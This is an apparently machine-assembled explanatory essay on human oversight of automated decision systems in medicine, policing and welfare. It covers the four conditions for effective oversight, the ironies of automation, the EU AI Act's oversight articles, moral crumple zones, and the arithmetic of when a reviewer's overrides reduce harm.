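# Human oversight of critical decisions: when it is sufficient, and what the overseer needs to know and notice

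## What human oversight is and what it requires

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an automated system and intervening to prevent harm. Hospitals, employers, police forces and armies rely on it because automated systems are useful but sometimes go wrong, and somebody has to catch the errors. The person with that task is the overseer, whatever their job title.

A radiologist on a night shift is reviewing a CT scan of the head of a patient who has had a fall. A software tool has already analysed the scan for an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. For this patient it highlights nothing and gives a low probability. The radiologist looks at the images, agrees with the tool and signs the report, and the patient goes home. If the tool was wrong, the radiologist was the last person in a position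 to notice. This invented case follows a scenario that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses to work out who oversees what in a hospital.

Sending that patient home is a critical decision. A decision is critical if a mistake would do severe harm, or would be hard to reverse, or would fall on people who did not choose to run the risk. Any one of these is enough, and here all three hold: an untreated bleed can kill, the hours for early treatment do not come back, and nobody asked the patient whether software should read the scan. (Software that recommends films meets none of them.)

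The radiologist is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default, and can stop it. For example, a radiologist is on the loop if the hospital lets the tool sort the queue of waiting scans by urgency while the radiologist watches the list and can reorder it. A report waits until the radiologist in the loop approves it, but the tool's ranking stands, mistakes included, unless the radiologist on the loop changes it. Being in the loop is often safer for that reason, but a signature doesn't show whether the radiologist studied the scan before signing.

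Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on a risk that monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process, or passing the case to someone senior. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring breaks down if the relevant information is missing, or if the overseer fails to notice it or misreads it. Intervention can fail even when monitoring succeeds. For example, a radiologist who has spotted a bleed may lack the authority to change the report, or a workable way of doing so in time.

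The same 20 researchers, who draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, offer a working definition of oversight as deliberate work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The effectiveness of oversight is how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm.

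Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, meaning that somebody has assigned the task and trained a person for it. A colleague who happens to glance at the screen does not count. Because harm is the measure, a hospital cannot show that its oversight works by producing a file of signatures. The definition also allows several people to share oversight. Only the radiologist can help tonight's patient, by correcting the report. A developer watches months of results for drift, the gradual decline of a model as conditions change, and a compliance officer reads patient reports and can demand retraining.

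Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for human oversight, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must find wrong outputs without being alerted to them. In synergy, the person and the system together perform better than either would alone. An organisation that writes "human oversight" into a policy without saying which of these it expects has not done the hardest part of the design.

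### The four conditions

A definition based on results is useful for deciding what to measure once a system is running, but someone setting up the role beforehand needs to know what the overseer will need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from the aim of reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if an available action would avert it, they know about the risk and which action to take, they can carry out that action, and they want to.

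The first condition is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may mean a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object in an office where nobody acts on objections. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. A working button that would halt a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one.

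Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would do. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a radiologist who saw only the tool's probability estimate, and never the images, would have no evidence to compare it with.

The overseer also needs self-control in a broad sense, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which undermines self-control because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. On their account, a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as a robot arm swings toward a colleague is still self-controlled, because the split-second movement carries out a decision.

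Organisations find the last condition, fitting intentions, the easiest to assume. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use the override to push down applicants whom the software ranked highly. In a more ordinary case, a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone whenever correcting it means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. An overseer who must file a report after every override, and fears having no good explanation, may let a doubtful output pass.

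A single cause, such as a shortage of time, can undermine several conditions for oversight at once. An overseer who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not have time to understand it, and if the override is available for only a split second, they may not reach the button.

Sterz and colleagues compress the account into a formula: an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. They take causal power, epistemic access and self-control to be what moral responsibility consists of. One consequence is uncomfortable for employers. An organisation that gives a person the title of overseer and withholds the means to act has not made that person morally responsible for what the system does. (Legal liability is a different matter, and the paper warns against reading the formula as law.)

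The account is conceptual and deliberately doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts. It also leaves open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. The four conditions are therefore most useful for finding failures. Oversight will not work if one of them is plainly absent, but it still needs to be tested when all four seem present.

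### What automation does to the overseer

Automation can cause an overseer who meets all four conditions at first to lose some of them later. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when something abnormal happens. Operators therefore have to handle the rare, hard cases without the practice they used to get from the ordinary ones, which the machine now handles.

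She explains that physical skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching the automatic controls may take over as a beginner. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. Operators also take over when the plant is misbehaving and takes more skill than usual to control. Knowledge fades too, since people recall quickly only what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has not had that time.

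Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Similarly, a doctor who read thousands of scans before the tool arrived may have skills that a trainee who has always seen the highlighted regions lacks, though her paper cannot establish this about radiology.

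Her second argument concerns monitoring. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". She also cited vigilance research which found that even motivated people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens.

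Oversight can be called "impossible" when a person has the same data as the computer and must verify in real time that it has followed its rules. The task is less clearly impossible when the overseer knows something the system does not. For example, the radiologist can examine the patient or ask the ambulance crew how hard the fall was. If the patient is drowsy and has one enlarged pupil, that is a reason to doubt a low score, however good the tool is on average.

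Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover the plant. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought human takeover was useless and a reliable automatic response was needed. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

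### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), and AI in certain products listed in Annex I, which Union safety law already regulates. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

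Article 14 places no direct duty on the overseer. It lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
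- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

An extra rule for remote biometric identification bars the deployer, the organisation using the system, from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although Union or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

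Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of the Act with their four conditions. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Almost nothing in this version corresponds to fitting intentions. They also noticed that the list of oversight requirements covers the system's output but not its input, though an overseer who does not know the input data may be unable to judge the output.

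The item on automation bias is the strangest of the five because it singles out one psychological effect and requires awareness of it. A radiologist can know that people over-trust software and still over-trust it when tired. Whether awareness changes behaviour is a question for experiments. It is also not obvious how an inspector would check that an overseer is aware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats it as an unsolved problem to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias.

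None of these duties applies yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Annex I products include medical devices, so the later date would apply to a high-risk haemorrhage detector. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a detector in 2027 and run it unchanged without Article 14 ever applying to it.

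### Counting an overseer's mistakes

There is no legal standard for "effective" oversight, so a natural starting point is to count the overseer's right and wrong decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for signs of a problem among many cases where there is none. When an output is wrong, the overseer can object to it (a hit) or let it through (a miss). When an output is correct, the overseer can accept it or object to it (a false alarm). If the overseer acts on a false alarm and reverses the correct output, that is a false override. The base rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.

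Here is an illustration with 1,000 scans and a base rate of 5%:

| | Tool is wrong | Tool is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects | 40 (hits) | 19 (false alarms) | 59 |
| Overseer accepts | 10 (misses) | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This overseer catches 80% of the errors and objects to 2% of the correct outputs. If every objection reverses the output, the number of wrong results falls from 50 to 29, made up of 10 missed errors and 19 correct outputs that were wrongly reversed.

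If the tool improves until it is wrong in only 5 scans out of 1,000 and the overseer's skill stays the same, the overseer catches 4 of the 5 errors and raises about 20 false alarms. Only one objection in six is right, and with the overseer's changes the number of wrong results rises from 5 to about 21. This could still be worthwhile, because a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, but the hospital has to make that judgment openly, since the number of wrong results doesn't settle it. Assuming equal skill is also optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

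Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of oversight. An overseer who approves everything without looking catches none of the tool's errors, yet is right in 95% of cases with the first tool, against 97.1% for the careful overseer. With the better tool, the careless overseer is right in 99.5% of cases and the careful one in 97.9%.

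## The argument that a human in the loop is not enough, and the case for keeping one

An overseer who approves everything can look accurate, because the tool is usually right. An organisation makes a related mistake when it treats the overseer's existence as a sign that the system is safe. The argument against doing so is short:

1. A measure is a safeguard only if it lowers expected harm (the harm of each possible failure multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them).
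2. An overseer lowers expected harm only by noticing that something is wrong, understanding it well enough to choose a remedy, and acting in time.
3. Assigning a person to the task guarantees none of these.
4. So the fact that an organisation has assigned somebody is no evidence that the system is safe.

The steps in the second premise multiply. Suppose an overseer notices 80% of a tool's errors, understands 80% of those, and acts in time on 80% of the ones they understand. They stop about 51% of the errors. If the tool is wrong in 50 scans out of 1,000, about 24 wrong results still reach patients, and any correct outputs that the overseer wrongly reverses come on top. (The premise has exceptions. An approval step can reduce harm merely by slowing a system down, though few organisations appoint a reviewer for that reason.)

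The conclusion that appointing an overseer is no evidence of a system's safety doesn't quite follow. An observation can support a claim without guaranteeing it, as long as the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The argument therefore needs another premise, that organisations appoint overseers for unsafe systems about as often as for safe ones. This is true where the law requires an overseer for every high-risk system, because safe and dangerous systems alike then have one. Where no law applies, a firm that pays for a reviewer may be more careful, and the appointment would be weak evidence of safety.

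With that repair, the argument is hard to reject, but it commits its supporters to very little. Someone could accept it and still believe that most overseers do their job well, as long as they agree that an organisation has to show this. The stronger claim is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. That claim needs evidence about how people and institutions behave.

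### The strong claim

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the strong claim that a human in the loop is not enough in the public sector. Green collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance, court cases and manuals for risk-assessment tools, and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion over the decision. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

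He thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve", and in high-stakes settings a person typically makes the final decision already. Discretion fails because people use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk assessments, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement. They suggest that overseers need the authority to override the system, which judges already have. They also suggest that overseers need to understand the system, although explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations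 more, and that they should weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Officers who made the threefold overestimate in the London result could still have stopped half of the system's errors. For example, if we invent some numbers, a system might produce 100 matches, of which 20 are correct, and the officers might accept 60. In the best case those 60 include all 20 correct matches, so the officers have rejected 40 of the 80 wrong ones. Their judgment is poor, and 40 people still face the police because of a mistake, but without the officers it would be 80. Oversight this unreliable can still be useful, depending on the alternative. The officers look helpful if the alternative is the same system acting alone. If the alternative is a police force without facial recognition, their presence may have helped to justify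 40 wrongful stops.

The evidence about judges is also mixed. A judge who detains someone the tool would release may be prejudiced or may have relevant information that the tool doesn't use, and detention rates alone don't show which. The difference in how judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score is stronger evidence that discretion allows bias.

Green reports one contrary result. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a screening tool to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they were able to override many of its errors. Green also says that better design might improve oversight, though how far is an open empirical question. He doubts that it could fully fix the problem, partly for Bainbridge's reason, that people have to check a system their employer adopted because it outperforms them. He also notes that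 policymakers want both consistent rule-following and flexible discretion, which leaves no clear measure of success. His evidence supports a more cautious claim, that people mostly do not oversee algorithms reliably under the arrangements researchers have studied.

The other half of the strong claim concerns how oversight policies affect everyone else's scrutiny. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with all three. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

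Green finds this circular, because if the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's reassurance is empty. That argument is slightly overstated, since a score could change some sentences without having changed this one. But the court's general rule, that a score may inform a sentence without determining it, is very hard for a judge to follow. In experiments with simulated cases, people given risk assessments put more weight on risk relative to other considerations without realising it.

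The Austrian employment service also used human oversight to defend its algorithm. It first praised the algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. This doesn't show that the agency would have dropped the algorithm without that defence. The link between oversight and the use of an algorithm is closer in *Loomis*, since the court made discretion a condition of using the software.

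### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also move blame onto the overseer. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although Green notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

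One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which made things worse. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

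In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The aircraft switched to a mode that left the pilots in control without the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical one didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

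Her most persuasive point, which doesn't depend on journalists, is that US certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Moral crumple zones don't always form. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects operators to be blamed when an accident is dramatic and the news breaks before anyone has investigated. She writes about public perception, mainly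 in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is, and the operators in two of them did make matters worse.

By Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer who lacks the means to act is not morally responsible for the outcome. Elish's cases suggest that the public may blame the overseer anyway. A company therefore has a reason besides preventing harm to keep a person in the loop, since that person may take the blame when the system fails. This reason gets stronger as the system gets less reliable.

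### Twelve questionable assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines twelve assumptions about oversight and counters each with a real example. Two assumptions are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about the operators.

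| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI tool's suggestions were wrong |
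| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a tool's predictions of who would reoffend |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
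| Operators have a workable way to override | Polish job-centre advisers had the power to override, but managers sometimes forbade it |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a defective system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
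| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe was watching television on her phone |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices |

The Polish and Australian cases are the most instructive because the operators had formal power over the result. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

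The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers wanted volume. The EDPS considers that these employees had the power and the understanding to intervene, which makes Robodebt largely a failure of intentions, although those intentions came from management.

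These examples show that the assumptions cannot be taken for granted, but not how often each one is false. A few are also only loosely relevant. The British advisory group was an outside body whose members did not review individual grades. The 737 MAX case cannot settle whether people and machines generally work better together, a question researchers have studied by pooling the results of many experiments.

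The Durham example has a different weakness. Officers may frequently follow a tool because they defer to it blindly or because it is usually right, and their agreement rate means little without knowing how often the tool was wrong. The same ambiguity affects an audit, cited by the EDPS, of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. Even the careful overseer in the earlier example with 1,000 scans accepted 94% of the outputs.

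The EDPS would keep human oversight as one of several complementary measures. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the system is making the decisions by itself, and to design the oversight accordingly.

### What a person can know that the system does not

Defenders of human oversight have a famous example in Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the centre's computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly judged that the warning was false. A satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

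Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, though people sometimes describe him as a man who refused to launch nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on what he told his superiors and when. According to Chatham House, he reported a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, this could have led to a preliminary command that prepared the chain of command for a launch order. Somebody else would still have had to give that order, and nobody knows whether they would have.

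Petrov told interviewers that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. But Physics Today reports that he also had reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, since five could not cripple the Soviet Union, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable but would pick up missiles only some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

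Bainbridge's "impossible task" becomes possible in a case like this. Petrov could check the computer's work against information other than the computer's own data. He knew something about nuclear strategy and the satellites' record, and he had a second instrument in which sunlight could not cause the same error.

Even so, the example proves less than people often think. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would have given the same answer that night. Petrov was right once, and nobody can say what he would have done in a real attack, particularly a small one, when his main reason for doubting the alarm would have misled him. His story is also famous because it ended well. Measuring how well human judgment does in such posts would require counting the officers who passed on false alarms or dismissed true ones. The case does establish that a person with independent knowledge can catch an error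 that the system cannot catch in itself, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a person who lacks that knowledge.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed that the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. The next officer on duty therefore had little reason to think that a correct override would help his career.

### Reasons for oversight other than catching errors

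So far the only measure of oversight has been how much harm it prevents. Some people would want a person involved even if that person caught very few errors, because they value human dignity, accountability, or the right to contest a decision.

Twelve of the laws in Green's survey explicitly let a person subject to an automated decision request a human review. Unlike someone monitoring the system, the reviewer doesn't have to find a rare error in a long stream of correct outputs, because the complainant points to it and may bring evidence that the system never had. Green objects that the right helps only after the harm has begun, and that many people lack the means or knowledge to use it. Those are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone. He also expects reviewers to decide appeals badly, but much of his evidence comes from people working alongside an algorithm, without a complainant to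 tell them what it got wrong.

The argument from dignity is that nobody should lose their liberty or income through a process that cannot take their circumstances into account. Despite his doubts about oversight, Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and he cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, because a defendant might reasonably want a hearing before a judge even if software would make fewer mistakes. But an official who approves hundreds of files without reading them has given nobody a real hearing, and a letter stating that "a human reviewed your case" would mislead the people who receive it.

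Accountability is the weakest reason for having a frontline reviewer, who usually didn't choose the system, design its interface or set the workload. Holding the reviewer answerable for the result creates the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The EDPS similarly argues that when an operator misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts to manage. Accountability requires a named official who decided to use the system and has the power to withdraw it. A reviewer can contribute by recording errors, if the records reach that official.

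An organisation may therefore have good reasons to keep a person in the process even if that person catches few mistakes, but it should not then count them as a safety measure.

### Designing oversight on the assumption that overseers fail

Johann Laux, who studies the regulation of AI, accepts much of the criticism but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He starts from an idea in democratic theory. Democracies don't earn trust by assuming that officials are wise and honest. They hold elections, separate powers and put twelve people on a jury because any one of them might be corrupt. Laux argues that organisations should treat overseers in the same way, and build the role around the possibility that the person in it is incompetent or has the wrong incentives. The EDPS includes his six principles in a survey of practical approaches, from which an organisation might use some or all:

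- **Justification:** the organisation explains in a detailed report why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** people in supervisory roles, such as auditors, serve limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies share the supervision.
- **Limited competence:** each institution has a narrow mandate, so that none monopolises the decisions.
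- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge the institution in court.
- **Transparency:** the institution discloses how the oversight works, how it performed in tests, and whether it is genuine or symbolic.

Laux acknowledges that these principles do more for incentives than for competence. Rotation stops auditors from growing too close to a company, but it also removes them as they become good at the job. Court challenges and published results might have exposed the pressure on Robodebt staff much earlier. They would do less for a radiologist misled by a wrong suggestion, and a second radiologist who sees the same suggestion may make the same mistake. Much of Green's evidence concerns errors of judgment like these, so Laux's proposal is least certain to help with the problems that Green's
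 evidence supports most strongly.

Justification is the principle that bears most directly on competence. Here Laux borrows from Green, whose remedy includes requiring agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. Laux adds that deaths and injuries are a fairly uncontroversial benchmark for such evidence, but that people disagree about what makes a decision fair. An agency therefore cannot show that its overseers protect fairness until it has defined fairness.

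## Deciding what oversight must achieve, and whether review helps

Safety also has to be defined before anyone can test for it. A hospital that appoints doctors to oversee an AI system has to say what the doctors should achieve and what result would count as failure.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. One hospital applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them and may change them. Patients would probably prefer the hospital with the doctors, since in studies people are more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a person is involved. But suppose DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors, working alone, 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, then out of 100 patients, only DocBot gets 18 right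 and only the doctors get 8 right. Doctors who overrode DocBot at every disagreement would correct 8 diagnoses and make 18 wrong, so review helps only if they can tell these two groups of cases apart.

Whether the doctors need to find wrong plans that look right depends on whether the hospital's goal is handover, error detection or synergy, the three goals that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. For handover, the doctors don't have to find such plans, but they must know enough about the patient to take over safely. However, handover relies on the software to detect its own limits, which the symptom checker that missed heart attacks did not do.

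A hospital that chooses error detection as its goal may count only the errors its doctors catch and overlook the good plans they make worse. Synergy also accounts for this harm, because it requires doctors to correct the wrong plans and leave the right ones alone. That is a demanding standard, and a hospital that only wants doctors to take over when the software goes down does not need to meet it.

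### The system alone or the person alone

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that oversight may count as successful if the person and the system together either outperform the system alone or do no worse than the person alone. Oversight can meet the second benchmark but fail the first. If 85% of the reviewed diagnoses are right, for example, they are more accurate than the doctors' own (80%) but less accurate than DocBot's (90%).

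Review should be compared with what the hospital would do otherwise. If the hospital would let DocBot decide alone, review is worthwhile only if the reviewers do better than DocBot. If the law forbids letting DocBot decide alone, the alternative is doctors working without DocBot, and 85% is an improvement.

An organisation can exploit the choice of benchmark. When the system is much better than the staff, almost any use of its advice improves on the staff's unaided performance, so that benchmark is easy to beat. It becomes the harder one when the system breaks down. Suppose a faulty update cuts DocBot's accuracy to 50%, and the doctors' corrections raise it to 65%. That is better than the software alone but worse than the doctors' unaided accuracy, so patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched DocBot off. A hospital that wants protection against breakdowns should therefore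 compare the reviewed results with the doctors' unaided performance, even if DocBot normally outperforms them.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. A reviewer catches 120 (60%) of the errors but wrongly reverses 294 (3%) of the 9,800 correct decisions. The 80 missed errors and 294 wrong reversals add up to 374 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as without the reviewer.

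The reviewer prevents 120 errors but introduces 294 new ones, so review helps only if a missed error does more than 294 / 120 = 2.45 times as much harm as a false override.

The general condition follows in the same way. Let *b* be the base rate of errors, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error and *F* the cost of a false override. For each decision, review prevents an average harm of *b* × *c* × *M* and causes an average harm of (1 − *b*) × *f* × *F*. It pays if the harm it prevents is greater, which means that

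*M* / *F* > (1 − *b*) × *f* / (*b* × *c*)

This assumes that a caught error becomes a correct result and that the reviewer's time is free. (If it isn't, add its cost per decision to the harm that review causes.) The table changes one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Errors without review | Errors with review | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 374 | 2.45 |
| Reviewer catches every error | 200 | 294 | 1.47 |
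| Reviewer wrongly reverses 0.5% | 200 | 129 | 0.41 |
| System is wrong in 10% of cases | 1,000 | 670 | 0.45 |
| System is wrong in 0.2% of cases | 20 | 307 | 25 |

Review clearly helps when the ratio is below 1, because it then reduces the number of errors, and a missed error usually does at least as much harm as a false override. This reviewer would bring the ratio below 1 with any system that is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. With the original system, the reviewer could not do so even by catching every error, but could by wrongly reversing fewer than about 1.2% of correct decisions. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false overrides applies to a very large number of correct decisions. But employers can't simply make overriding harder, because more real errors might then get through.

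Only 120 of this reviewer's 414 reversals (29%) are right, but the reviewer may still be judging well. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the reviewer should reverse any decision with more than a one in eleven chance of being wrong, even though many of those reversals will be mistakes.

The harm from a false override also depends on which finding the reviewer rejects. If a radiologist overrules a haemorrhage detector that correctly reports no bleeding, the patient gets an unnecessary second scan, but if the radiologist overrules a correct report of a bleed, the patient may die. A hospital should therefore do the calculation separately for positive and negative findings.

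### How often overrides are right

If all errors are equally serious, a reviewer improves on the system only if their overrides are right more often than wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person is right in most of the cases where they disagree and the final decision follows the person.

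They also counted such cases in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer (simulated in five studies), and then gave a final diagnosis. Here, an override means a clinician kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
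| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 83% | 73% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 78% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

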